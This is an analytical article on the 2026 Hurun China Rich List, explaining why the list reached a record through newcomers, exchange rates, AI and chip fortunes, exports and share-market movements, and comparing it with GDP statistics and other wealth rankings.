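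That advantage lasts only as long as new orders keep coming, as with developers' advance sales. Shipowners tend to order many vessels when freight rates are high and very few when rates are low. Chen and Fan's gain may therefore depend as heavily on the shipping cycle as Zhu Yiming's does on memory prices.

#### Midea and CATL

The other two large manufacturers, Midea and CATL, had good but not spectacular years. Hurun attributes the Midea family's gain of 32 billion yuan to steady results, growing sales to businesses and the company's expansion abroad. CATL benefited from demand for electric cars and energy-storage batteries. Five people from CATL are on the list, and founder Robin Zeng's fortune grew by 55 billion yuan.

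Some of this came from the market as a whole. The main share index in Shenzhen, where both companies have most of their shares, rose by 8% over the year. Hong Kong's Hang Seng index fell by 1%, or about 7% in yuan. This gave owners with shares in Shenzhen an advantage of about 15 percentage points over those with shares in Hong Kong, even if their companies performed equally well. Nongfu Spring, Pop Mart, Xiaomi and Tencent are all listed in Hong Kong.

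Midea and Xiaomi both sell appliances to Chinese households, but the family behind Midea gained 12% while Xiaomi's Lei Jun lost about half his fortune. Midea depends less on household spending because it also sells to businesses, and it doesn't have to buy memory for millions of phones. The family rose from eighth place to fifth on the list, partly because people who had been ahead of them lost money.

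#### What separates winners from losers

The successful manufacturers sold mostly to businesses such as shipping companies, carmakers, power companies and oil producers. Many of these customers were still buying, while Chinese households were cautious and developers were cutting their spending by a fifth.

If this is right, the manufacturers most likely to have lost money are those who supply builders, such as makers of cement, steel, lifts and bathroom fittings. As well as the housing slump, they faced a 5.7% fall in investment in buildings, machinery and infrastructure across the whole economy in the first half of 2026, according to the official figures that Pictet cites.

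Hoogewerf instead attributes the difference between those who rose and those who fell to selling abroad. He points to the carmaker BYD, whose overseas sales grew by 70% in the first half of the year. Foreign sales helped some manufacturers, but Wang Ning's fortune fell even though his dolls were a worldwide craze.

The label "traditional" is also a problem because a manufacturer can lose it by succeeding. Hengli began in textiles and chemicals, both traditional industries, yet Hoogewerf now presents it as a leading example of high-end equipment. CATL can count as new energy. When successful companies move into newer categories, the ones left behind will look weak almost by definition. Without the tanker orders, Hurun would probably still describe Chen and Fan as textile and chemical manufacturers and count any loss they made against traditional manufacturing.

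## What the record of 1,529 people consists of

Most people who were already on the Hurun China Rich List did not become richer in 2026. The list grew because 263 people joined and only 167 left.

### Newcomers, departures and everyone else

Hurun counted 785 fortunes that grew and 911 that shrank or stayed the same, according to 新浪财经. The 785 include all the newcomers, and the 911 include everyone who dropped off the list. Everyone else counted was on the list in both years.

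| | Hurun's count | Newcomers or departures | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 785 | 263 newcomers | 522 |
| Poorer or unchanged | 911 | 167 departures | 744 |
| Total | 1,696 | 430 | 1,266 |

Only 41% of those who stayed on the list grew richer, although the main share indices in Shenzhen and Shanghai both rose. Hurun doesn't separate fortunes that shrank from those that stayed the same, so the share who lost money is probably somewhat below the remaining 59%.

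Removing 167 people from the 2025 list of 1,434 and adding 263 gives 1,530, one more than the published total of 1,529. Merging two relatives' entries into one would produce this difference, but Hurun doesn't explain it.

The 167 people who dropped off in 2026 made up 11.6% of the previous year's list, compared with 3.5% in 2025. The 2026 rate is closer to that of 2023, when 13.7% left and the list shrank. But 263 people joined in 2026, compared with 115 in 2023, so the record depended on an unusually large number of newcomers.

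Hoogewerf said the newcomers came mainly from semiconductors, AI, robotics and industrial products. A year earlier, most new names had come from industrial products, healthcare and new kinds of consumer goods, according to *Hurun rich list mirrors nation's innovative forte* (Shi, 2025). The 2026 newcomers also include three founders of rocket companies: Zhang Changwu of LandSpace, Kang Yonglai of Space Pioneer and Yang Yiqiang of CAS Space.

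The four DeepSeek shareholders and the nine other new AI, chip and robot founders whom Hurun singled out make up only 5% of the newcomers. Hurun has not published a breakdown of the rest by industry.

Some newcomers may be heirs. Among people aged 40 or under on the 2026 list, 98 inherited their wealth and 40 made it themselves. Among those aged 35 or under, heirs outnumber founders by 53 to six.

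Inheritance can lengthen the list without creating any wealth. Lee Shau-kee of Henderson Land had one entry in 2024. After his death, the 2025 table that Caproasia published listed his two sons separately, with US$13.6 billion each.

### The extra 2.1 trillion yuan

The list's combined wealth rose by 7% and the number of people on it by 6.6%, so the average fortune stayed at about 20.9 billion yuan (29.9 trillion divided by 1,434 people, then 32 trillion divided by 1,529).

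Most people on the list have much less than the average. Hurun also reports how many fortunes are at least 10 billion yuan and how many are at least 100 billion, so the list can be divided by size.

| Size of fortune | People in 2025 | People in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion yuan or more | 41 | 43 | +2 |
| 10 to 100 billion yuan | 709 | 776 | +67 |
| 5 to 10 billion yuan | 684 | 710 | +26 |
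| Total | 1,434 | 1,529 | +95 |

The median fortune is a little over 10 billion yuan, about half the average. Most of the increase in the number of people was in the middle band, so people narrowly passing the cut-off don't fully explain the record.

Newcomers account for much of the extra money, since their whole fortunes count as growth. Seven of them, from Liang Wenfeng with 280 billion yuan down to Yan Junjie with 22.5 billion, had a combined 541 billion. The other 256 had at least 5 billion each, which adds a minimum of 1.28 trillion. In total, newcomers added at least 1.8 trillion yuan.

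When someone leaves the list, the total falls by their entire previous fortune. A person whose fortune slips from 5.2 billion yuan to 4.8 billion has lost 0.4 billion, but the total falls by 5.2 billion. The 167 departures must have removed at least 0.8 trillion yuan.

If newcomers and departures were both at these minimums, the people on both lists gained about 1.1 trillion yuan, or 4%. If the 256 lesser-known newcomers averaged 8 billion yuan instead of 5 billion, the gain falls to about 0.35 trillion, or 1%. In both cases, the wealth of people who were already rich grew far less as a group than the headline increase.

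#### The ten largest gains

证券时报 reported that the ten largest gains, including those of newcomers, were equal to 56% of the 2.1 trillion yuan increase. That is about 1.18 trillion yuan. The increase is net of losses, so 56% is not the ten entries' share of all gains. If two people gain 10 billion yuan each and a third loses 15 billion, the total rises by 5 billion, and each winner's gain equals 200% of the increase.

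The losses in 2026 were large. The table uses 2026 figures from 东方财富网's *超6000亿！胡润百富榜出炉 张一鸣断层领先* (2026). The figure for Colin Huang's loss is a minimum, because he fell out of the top ten and so had at most the 205 billion yuan held by the person in tenth place.

| Founder | Company | 2025 | 2026 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei Jun | Xiaomi | 326 billion yuan | 169 billion yuan | 157 billion yuan |
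| Zhong Shanshan | Nongfu Spring | 530 billion yuan | 410 billion yuan | 120 billion yuan |
| Pony Ma | Tencent | 465 billion yuan | 346 billion yuan | 119 billion yuan |
| Colin Huang | Pinduoduo | 314 billion yuan | 205 billion yuan or less | at least 109 billion yuan |
| Ding Lei | NetEase | 320 billion yuan | 275 billion yuan | 45 billion yuan |
| Jack Ma | Alibaba | 210 billion yuan | 185 billion yuan | 25 billion yuan |

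These six lost at least 575 billion yuan. The list's total wealth rose by 2.1 trillion yuan even after those losses and the 0.8 trillion that left with people who dropped off, so gains came to at least 3.5 trillion. The ten largest gains were therefore at most a third of the total, and probably less, because hundreds of other people also lost money. That is still a large share for a list this long.

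Five of the six people whose fortunes fell made their money in internet services or electronics. Hoogewerf's "two-speed economy" therefore also divides technology founders, with those of older internet companies mostly losing wealth.

The ten largest gains include Liang's entire 280 billion yuan because Hurun did not list him in 2025. If it had listed him that year at New Fortune's estimate of 184.6 billion, the overall increase would have been smaller, and the ten largest gains would still have equalled about 52% of it.

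Hoogewerf said these gains came mainly from AI and semiconductors. The six largest that can be identified are those of Liang, Zhang Yiming, the Hengli couple, the Lin family of King Slide, Zhu Yiming and the Wangs of Zhongji Innolight. They add up to 875 billion yuan, which leaves an average of about 75 billion for the other four.

Hengli is the clear exception to Hoogewerf's description. *“江苏首富”身家一年暴涨1120亿元，成为最令胡润意外的超级富豪* (马, 2026) reports that the couple's listed shipbuilder, Songfa, made a net profit of 3.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier. Few of the AI fortunes come from companies with comparable profits.

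The combined wealth of the top ten fell slightly, from about 3.49 trillion yuan in 2025 to about 3.44 trillion in 2026. Liang, Chen Tianshi and the Hengli couple replaced Lei Jun, Colin Huang and Li Shufu. Zhang's lead now obscures the decline in the total. He has 260 billion yuan more than Zhong in second place, a gap slightly larger than the entire fortune of Li Ka-shing and his elder son.

### The record and the cut-off

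Hurun has published longer lists. The 2021 edition tracked 2,918 people, according to *New list of richest people in China* (Barrett, 2021), but the cut-off was then 2 billion yuan. Hurun raised it to 5 billion yuan for the 2022 list.

Only 1,465 people on the 2021 list had at least 5 billion yuan. This total is the sum of the 1,305 people that *Hurun China Rich List 2022 released* (Shi, 2022) gives for 2022 and the net loss of 160 that the South China Morning Post's *Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba founders see fortunes plunge* reports.

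The 2026 count is therefore a record at this cut-off, by 64 people, or 4.4%. Total wealth is also 7% higher than in 2021. Shi puts the total at 24.5 trillion yuan in 2022 after an 18% fall, which implies about 29.9 trillion in 2021. The 2025 total was almost exactly the same as in 2021, so the whole increase came in the past year.

The 2021 list was the first to include entrepreneurs from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, who accounted for about a third of that year's growth, so comparisons with earlier lists need more care. In 2026 Hurun counted 1,282 people living in mainland China, 115 in Taiwan, 102 in Hong Kong and 30 outside China. Without the residents of Hong Kong and Taiwan, the list would have 1,312 names, still 50% more than the roughly 875 people who had at least 5 billion yuan in 2019. The wider coverage therefore explains only part of the longer-term growth.

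### Dollar billionaires and the exchange rate

Hurun counted 1,176 dollar billionaires in 2026, 155 more than in 2025 but nine fewer than the 1,185 it counted in 2021.

The yuan's rise against the dollar affects every dollar figure on the list. Dividing Zhong's 2025 fortune of 530 billion yuan by its dollar value of US$74.3 billion gives 7.13 yuan to the dollar. The same calculation for Zhang in 2026 gives 6.72.

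| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune needed to be a dollar billionaire | 7.13 billion yuan | 6.72 billion yuan | down 6% |
| Zhang Yiming, in yuan | 470 billion | 670 billion | up 43% |
| Zhang Yiming, in dollars | 65.9 billion | 99.7 billion | up 51% |
| Everyone on the list, in yuan | 29.9 trillion | 32 trillion | up 7% |
| Everyone on the list, in dollars | 4.2 trillion | 4.8 trillion | up 14% |

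Press reports often pair Hurun's percentage changes, which are in yuan, with dollar amounts. Fortune, for example, reports that Zhang has US$100 billion, "up 43%". Working backwards from those figures gives about US$70 billion for 2025, which is US$4 billion too high. Liu converts Zhang's 670 billion yuan to US$94 billion, which matches the 2025 exchange rate.

The stronger yuan also created dollar billionaires. Someone whose fortune stayed at 7 billion yuan was just short of a billion dollars in 2025 and above it in 2026.

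Hurun doesn't say how many people this affected, but the list allows a rough estimate. In 2026, 353 people had between 5 billion and 6.72 billion yuan, and 357 had between 6.72 billion and 10 billion. If the number of people falls smoothly as wealth rises across that range, about 60 had between 6.72 billion and 7.13 billion.

At the 2025 exchange rate, the number of dollar billionaires would have grown by about 95 (9%) rather than 155 (15%), matching the 9% rise in the number of people with at least 10 billion yuan. China's lead over the United States, which Fortune reports as 176 dollar billionaires, would be closer to 115.

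The exchange rate probably also explains why the yuan count is a record and the dollar count is not. In late August 2021 a dollar cost about 6.5 yuan, so becoming a dollar billionaire took fewer yuan than it does now. At that rate, the 2026 list would have had about 1,210 dollar billionaires.

The yuan figures are the better guide for people who live in China and own Chinese companies, because the dollar's fall alone added 6% to the dollar value of their businesses.

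### Industries

The next table converts the sector shares into numbers of people. The 2025 shares come from TOP创新区研究院 and the 2026 shares from 证券时报.

| Main industry | Share in 2025 | People in 2025 | Share in 2026 | People in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 16.5% | about 237 | 18.5% | about 283 |
| Consumer goods | 10.3% | about 148 | 9.7% | about 148 |
| Health | 9.8% | about 141 | 8.3% | about 127 |
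| Semiconductors | 6.4% or less | about 92 or fewer | 6.9% | about 106 |

The upper limit for semiconductors in 2025 follows from the ranking. Property was fourth that year with 6.4%, so semiconductors can't have had more.

Industrial products gained about 46 people, almost half of the list's net growth, and semiconductors gained at least 14. Health, the only industry in the table that shrank, lost about 14, although Hurun lists innovative drugs in its release among the industries that produced many new entrepreneurs. Founders of drug companies may have joined the list while owners of other health businesses left, but Hurun's figures don't separate the two groups.

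These four industries cover only 43% of the 2026 list. The other 865 people work in property, whose 2026 share was not published, and in industries such as finance, food, energy and entertainment. A complete account of who replaced whom is therefore impossible.

#### The top 100

Hurun reported in both 2025 and 2026 that 60% of the top 100 and five of the top ten came from advanced industries. Shi used the phrase "high-quality production sector" in 2025, and Liu listed semiconductors, AI, robotics and new energy in 2026.

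If Hurun meant roughly the same industries each time, their share of the top 100 did not grow in a year when AI and chip fortunes soared. Liang Wenfeng and Zhu Yiming certainly entered the top 100, and Wang Xingxing almost certainly did, so a similar number of other people from advanced industries must have dropped out.

Lei Jun and Li Shufu, who make electric cars, left the top ten in the same year that Liang and Chen Tianshi entered it. AI and chips there partly replaced other advanced industries, rather than property or consumer goods.

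Hurun may instead have narrowed its definition, in which case the two 60% figures can't be compared. They are also round numbers, so a change of a few people might not show.

### Cities

For the first time, Shenzhen had more people on the list than any other city. Hurun counts people by where they live, which may not be where their company has its headquarters.

| City | People in 2025 | People in 2026 | Change |
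|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 147 | 177 | +30 |
| Shanghai | 152 | 161 | +9 |
| Beijing | 146 | 140 | −6 |
| Hong Kong | 99 | 102 | +3 |
| Hangzhou | 84 | 88 | +4 |
| Suzhou | 48 | 61 | +13 |
| Guangzhou | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| Taipei | 53 | 58 | +5 |

Shenzhen and Suzhou together gained 43 people, nearly half the list's net growth. 新浪财经 attributes Shenzhen's rise to its concentration of semiconductor, AI and robot companies and to the recovery of technology shares on mainland exchanges. The growth in industrial products fits this explanation, because both cities have many manufacturers of parts for electronics and cars.

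Beijing's decline is harder to reconcile with an AI boom, because ByteDance, Zhipu and Cambricon all have their headquarters there. Shenzhen had one more person on the list than Beijing in 2025 and now has 37 more. AI developers have produced a few enormous fortunes, which add little to a count of people, while suppliers of parts and equipment have produced many smaller ones.

Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Unitree are based, gained only four people on the list. If the four DeepSeek shareholders and Unitree's Wang Xingxing all live there, the number of other Hangzhou residents on the list fell by one.

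## What the list shows about where wealth is created in China

Official statistics support Hoogewerf's description of "a two-speed economy", but with a different division between fast and slow sectors. GDP grew by 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Value added rose by 9.8% in software and information services, EconoTimes reported, and fell by 0.4% in real estate.

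Hoogewerf also put traditional manufacturing in the slow half. Manufacturing as a whole grew by 5.7% in the first three quarters, faster than the economy, according to 中国网's *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026). But high-tech manufacturers grew by 14.3% and pulled up the average, so many older factories must have grown more slowly. Construction was the industry that clearly shrank.

### Output by industry

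The table uses half-year figures from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter*. The shares of GDP are calculated from them.

| Industry | Value added, first half of 2026 | Share of GDP | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 18.2 trillion yuan | 26.2% | 5.5% |
| Wholesale and retail | 7.2 trillion yuan | 10.4% | 3.7% |
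| Finance | 5.5 trillion yuan | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Real estate | 4.1 trillion yuan | 5.9% | −0.2% |
| Software and information services | 4.1 trillion yuan | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Construction | 3.6 trillion yuan | 5.2% | −4.0% |

Software and real estate are now almost the same size. Software contributed roughly 0.6 percentage points of the economy's 4.7% growth in the half-year, and manufacturing contributed about 1.4 points. Chips, servers and robots count as manufacturing, so both figures include part of the technology boom.

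The real estate row understates housing's importance because it leaves out builders and their suppliers of steel, cement and furniture. *Third Quarter National Accounts* (Kruger, 2024) reports that academic studies that include these industries put property at 24% of GDP. Developers have cut investment sharply since then, so the share is probably lower now. The 24% figure is still a better guide than 5.9% to how much of the economy a housing slump can hurt.

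Some large parts of the economy hardly appear on the Hurun China Rich List. About 18% of GDP comes from services that include schools, hospitals, research and public administration, where few people can own a stake worth 5 billion yuan. State-owned banks and oil companies also produce a great deal without making a founder rich.

The job market changed little in the year of the record list. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in the first three quarters, the same as a year earlier, and wage income per person grew 5.3%.

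### Why shares move more than output

Value added measures what an industry produces in one period. The statistics bureau also describes it as the sum of workers' pay, net taxes on production, depreciation (the wear on buildings and machines) and business surplus. Shareholders have a claim only on the part left for owners, but in all future years as well as the current one.

A standard formula, the Gordon growth model, shows how much those future years matter:

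Value of a company = next year's payout to owners ÷ (return investors require − expected yearly growth)

Suppose a company will pay its owners 10 billion yuan next year and investors require a return of 10%.

| Expected yearly growth | Calculation | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 ÷ 0.07 | 143 billion yuan |
| 5% | 10 ÷ 0.05 | 200 billion yuan |
| 7% | 10 ÷ 0.03 | 333 billion yuan |

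If investors raise their growth forecast from 5% to 7%, the company's value rises by two-thirds, even though it produces no more this year. Its founder could rise many places on the list while GDP stayed the same.

Profits can also grow much faster than output. Profits at large industrial companies rose 15.7% in the first eight months of 2026, while industrial value added grew 5.3% in the first three quarters. Part of the gap comes from prices, because the bureau removes price changes when it calculates growth in value added. CXMT and other memory makers profited mainly from higher prices, so their boom raises share prices far more than measured growth.

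Companies can also grow while their market value falls. New Fortune found that the combined annual revenue of the companies behind its ten richest Chinese entrepreneurs grew by 60% between 2021 and 2025, to 3.8 trillion yuan, and their combined profit rose by 42%. Their market capitalisation fell from 13.5 trillion yuan to 13.2 trillion because investors had paid so much for the shares at the start of 2021.

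Hurun's totals swing in the same way. The list's combined wealth fell 18% in 2022, and rose 42% in 2025 and 7% in 2026. GDP growth in the third quarters of those years was 4.0%, 4.8% and 4.5%. A reader judging the economy by the list would have seen a slump and a boom, but the national accounts show fairly steady growth.

The list is more useful for comparing industries, since a large gap between two industries' fortunes shows where investors expect profits to grow. At least four factors could explain the gaps in 2026: demand for AI, exports, state support and where a company's shares trade.

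### AI demand

AI is the best explanation for the largest gains, most of which went to AI developers and their suppliers. Companies have also invested in expansion. In the first three quarters, investment rose by 58.7% in electronic circuit manufacturing, 20.2% in information services and 14.2% in chip manufacturing, Xinhua reported. Investment in the whole economy fell by 7.2%.

New Fortune's June 2026 ranking gives similar evidence. Its technology, media and telecoms group held 26.9% of the total wealth, the highest share ever, and the magazine attributes the group's growth almost entirely to AI.

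But the gains in the same ranking extended across several industries. Fortunes rose by 133% in metals, 102% in construction and building materials, and 76% in machinery and electrical equipment. The fortune of the family of Zhang Bo, who runs the aluminium producer China Hongqiao, grew by 165%, and the family returned to New Fortune's top ten after 13 years.

New Fortune credits new industries with much of the demand for metals and machinery, which is plausible because data centres, electric cars and power grids need a lot of metal. Building materials rose despite the housing slump, possibly because the category includes makers of glass-fibre cloth, which is used in the circuit boards of AI servers. If so, AI made some traditional manufacturers rich, and Hoogewerf's two groups overlap.

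Some technology fortunes fell despite demand for AI. Tencent's Pony Ma and Alibaba's Jack Ma both became poorer, even though both companies develop AI models.

### Exports

Hoogewerf said selling abroad was the dividing line between those who rose and those who fell, 新浪财经 reported. One in three people on the list, or about 510, has an export business. Among their companies, the phone maker Transsion sells almost entirely abroad, and the online fashion retailer Shein has no retail site for mainland shoppers.

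China's goods exports rose by 16.4% in the first three quarters and by 29.6% in September alone. Exports of machinery and electronics, which make up 64.3% of the total, grew by 23.7%, according to 央广网's *前三季度经济运行总体平稳 高质量发展取得新成效* (2026).

Hurun has not published how many exporters gained and how many lost, but New Fortune's figures for foreign sales allow a small test.

| Company | Share of revenue from abroad | Owner on the 2026 list | Change in fortune |
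|---|---|---|---|
| Midea | 43% | He Xiangjian and family | up 12% |
| CATL | over 30% | Robin Zeng | up 17% |
| Xiaomi | over 30% | Lei Jun | down 48% |
| ByteDance | 30% | Zhang Yiming | up 43% |
| Tencent | between 10% and 20% | Pony Ma | down 26% |
| Alibaba | between 10% and 20% | Jack Ma | down 12% |

Five of the six companies fit Hoogewerf's claim, but six are too few to establish a rule. Xiaomi is a serious exception because its owner had the largest loss on the list. ByteDance supports the claim only weakly because Hoogewerf attributes Zhang's gain to AI. Several other winners, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and the data-centre owner Zhou Chaonan, do not depend on exports.

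Exports and AI are also hard to separate. China's exports of integrated circuits rose 99.1% in the first three quarters, Liu reported, and a shortage caused by AI had pushed up memory chip prices worldwide. When an American cloud company buys optical modules from Zhongji Innolight, the sale counts both as AI demand and as a Chinese export.

Exporters can gain much more than the country does, because a company's revenue includes the full price of everything it sells abroad, while GDP counts exports minus imports. China's exports grew by about 3.3 trillion yuan in the first three quarters, but its imports grew faster, by 22.3%, so the surplus in goods rose by only about 0.2 trillion yuan.

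### State support

The Chinese government has promoted "new quality productive forces" with subsidies, public investment funds and easier access to the stock market. The Associated Press, in its report for Fortune, credits government support for the success of industries such as AI and electric vehicles.

Official support has been a poor guide to which fortunes grow. Solar companies had plenty of it, but their owners lost up to 80% of their wealth between 2021 and 2024. Support attracts many companies to the same industry, and when they all build factories, prices and profits can collapse. Electric cars are another favoured industry, but the carmakers Lei Jun and Li Shufu both left the top ten in 2026. By contrast, the Lin family of Taiwan's King Slide had one of the largest gains on the list, though the company is not part of Beijing's industrial policy.

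State support probably matters most for companies that could not yet survive without it. For example, regulators let Cambricon list on the STAR Market five years before its first annual profit.

### Place of listing

Between Hurun's snapshot dates, the main share index rose 8% in Shenzhen and 2.7% in Shanghai but fell about 7% in Hong Kong, measured in yuan.

These differences explain a good part of the moderate changes on the list. Robin Zeng's fortune grew 17% and the Midea family's 12%, only 9 and 4 percentage points more than the Shenzhen index. The market explains much less of the largest changes. Hong Kong's 7% fall accounts for about a quarter of Pony Ma's loss and a seventh of Lei Jun's, and it does not explain why the fortune of Zhipu's Liu Debing grew almost fivefold there between January and September.

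Where a company is listed also partly reflects its industry. Large internet and consumer companies such as Tencent, Xiaomi and Pop Mart trade in Hong Kong, while many electronics makers trade on the mainland. By the end of October 2025, electronics companies made up 12.42% of the mainland market's value, more than banks, according to *前三季度A股公司共赚4.7万亿元* (2025). Mainland indices may therefore have done better because they contained more companies that investors wanted, rather than because mainland investors pay more for the same company.

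Together, AI demand and exports best explain the largest gains, and the same sale often involves both. General share price movements explain many of the smaller changes. State support helped some technology companies reach the point where they could benefit from AI demand or exports.

### The official reading and the household economy

Chinese officials present the rise of technology as a successful shift in what drives the economy. Mao Shengyong, deputy head of the statistics bureau, said that "new drivers" contributed more than 40% of economic growth in the first three quarters, according to Beijing Daily's *前三季度国内生产总值超107万亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026). He counted high-end manufacturing, the digital economy and modern services among these drivers. Mao also argued that people should pay less attention to falling property investment and more to home sales, prices and unsold housing, some of which had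 improved.

The figure of 40% depends on a broad definition. The National Bureau of Statistics of China also measures what it calls the "three new" economy of new industries, new forms of business and new business models. This made up 18.39% of GDP in 2025 and grew by 6.2% before adjusting for prices (*The Value Added of the “Three New” Economy in 2025*, 2026). GDP grew by 4.0% on the same basis, so the "three new" economy contributed about 28% of the growth. The 40% and 28% figures cover different years and use different methods, but Mao's "new drivers" probably include a good deal of ordinary business services as well as advanced technology.

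The Hurun list shows the most successful private owners, who can prosper while most private companies are cutting back. Private investment fell by 10.4% in the first three quarters, and by 6.7% even without property development. Industrial value added grew by 4.3% at private companies, compared with 5.3% for industry overall. These figures give little support to the view of Bian Yongzu, an editor at a Chinese management magazine, who told Liu that the list reflected the vitality of the private economy.

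Economists outside the government, such as those at Pictet and PwC, put more weight on weak household spending, and the 2026 data support this view. Retail sales of goods and restaurant meals rose by only 1.1% in the first three quarters, although disposable income per person rose by 5.3%. Households were holding back on goods but not on everything, since spending on services grew by 5.0%.

Consumption also contributed a smaller share of growth than before. It provided 46.7% of growth in the first three quarters of 2026, slightly more than in the first half, Beijing Daily reported. In 2025 it provided 52%, or 2.6 of the 5.0 percentage points of growth, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026).

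The two sides disagree more about emphasis than about facts. EconoTimes reported that the statistics bureau itself described insufficient domestic demand as a prominent problem.

Weak household demand does not explain every consumer fortune that fell. Large retailers' sales of phones and other communications equipment rose by 18.1% in the first three quarters, perhaps partly because phones became more expensive. Xiaomi's problem is therefore more likely to be the cost of its parts, tougher competition or a share price that was too high in 2025 than weak demand for phones.

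### Other measures of wealth

Other rankings and surveys describe different dates and much larger groups of people, so they can seem to contradict the Hurun China Rich List.

| Measure | Date described | Whose wealth | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of East Asia and Hurun | Start of 2025 | Households with at least 100 million yuan | Number down 3.1% |
| UBS | 2025 | Everyone in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan | Wealth up 4.6% |
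| New Fortune 500 | Published in June 2026 | The 500 largest shareholdings | Wealth up 24.6% |
| Hurun China Rich List | 1 September 2026 | People with at least 5 billion yuan | Wealth up 7% |

The number of wealthy households fell to 18,200 in Beijing and 16,500 in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *Quarter of China’s ultra wealthy in Beijing and Shanghai* (2026). The Bank of East Asia and Hurun published these figures in June 2026, but they describe the start of 2025, before that year's big rise in share prices. The decline fits the shrinking rich list of 2024 much better than the record list of 2026.

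The UBS report is better evidence that the boom in the largest fortunes did not reach most people, because it covers 2025, when Hurun's total rose by 42%. UBS estimated that the number of dollar millionaires in mainland China grew by only 0.3% that year, to 5.3 million, according to Qi (2026) in *China’s millionaire growth lags the global average. Is the wealth boom over?*. Personal wealth worldwide grew by over 10%, more than twice as fast as in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

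Housing explains much of this. Mainland home prices fell by 4.1% in 2025, which offset strong share prices for families with most of their savings in a flat. The UBS economist James Mazeau warned that exchange rates and limited access to Chinese data had affected the estimates, but the difference between 4.6% and 42% is far too large for such errors alone to explain.

New Fortune's total rose faster than Hurun's in 2026 mainly because New Fortune started counting earlier. It published its previous ranking in June 2025, so its increase includes that summer's rally. Hurun started counting on 1 September 2025, after much of the rally had happened.

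New Fortune also counted far fewer rich people than Hurun, with 464 entrepreneurs worth at least 10 billion yuan against Hurun's 819 less than three months later. Hurun's total includes residents of Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan and other countries, but they make up only 16% of its list. Most of the difference must come from methods, such as how each compiler treats unlisted companies and family holdings, or from the change in share prices over the summer.

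The Standard reported that Forbes put Liang Wenfeng's fortune at US$11.5 billion, or about 80 billion yuan, in January 2026. Hurun's estimate in September was three and a half times as high, after DeepSeek's first funding round had set a valuation for the company.

Forbes estimated Lei Jun's fortune at US$30.4 billion in January, or about 212 billion yuan. If Forbes and Hurun valued his fortune in the same way, about 70% of his loss for the year had happened by then. Memory prices rose most steeply later, in the spring, so investors either expected the increase or had other reasons to sell Xiaomi shares.

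### Changes since the snapshot date

Prices have moved enough since 1 September to change the order of the top ten, though probably not the top two. Zhang Yiming would be far ahead of Zhong Shanshan even at ByteDance's November buyback price, and Zhong's stake in Nongfu Spring was worth almost the same on 27 October as on the snapshot date.

Securities Times reported that AI fortunes had generally grown by late October, but Chen Tianshi of Cambricon, whom Hoogewerf named as a candidate to become China's richest person one day, was an exception. His direct stake had fallen to less than 160 billion yuan, so he would probably have dropped from tenth place to below Jack Ma and Lei Jun, who had 185 billion and 169 billion yuan on the snapshot date.

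Liang Wenfeng may have moved up. DeepSeek was negotiating a second funding round in October, and a share price only 11% above June's would lift his fortune from 280 billion yuan to about 311 billion. If the fortunes above his had not changed, this would take him from seventh place to fifth, ahead of the families behind Hengli and Midea.
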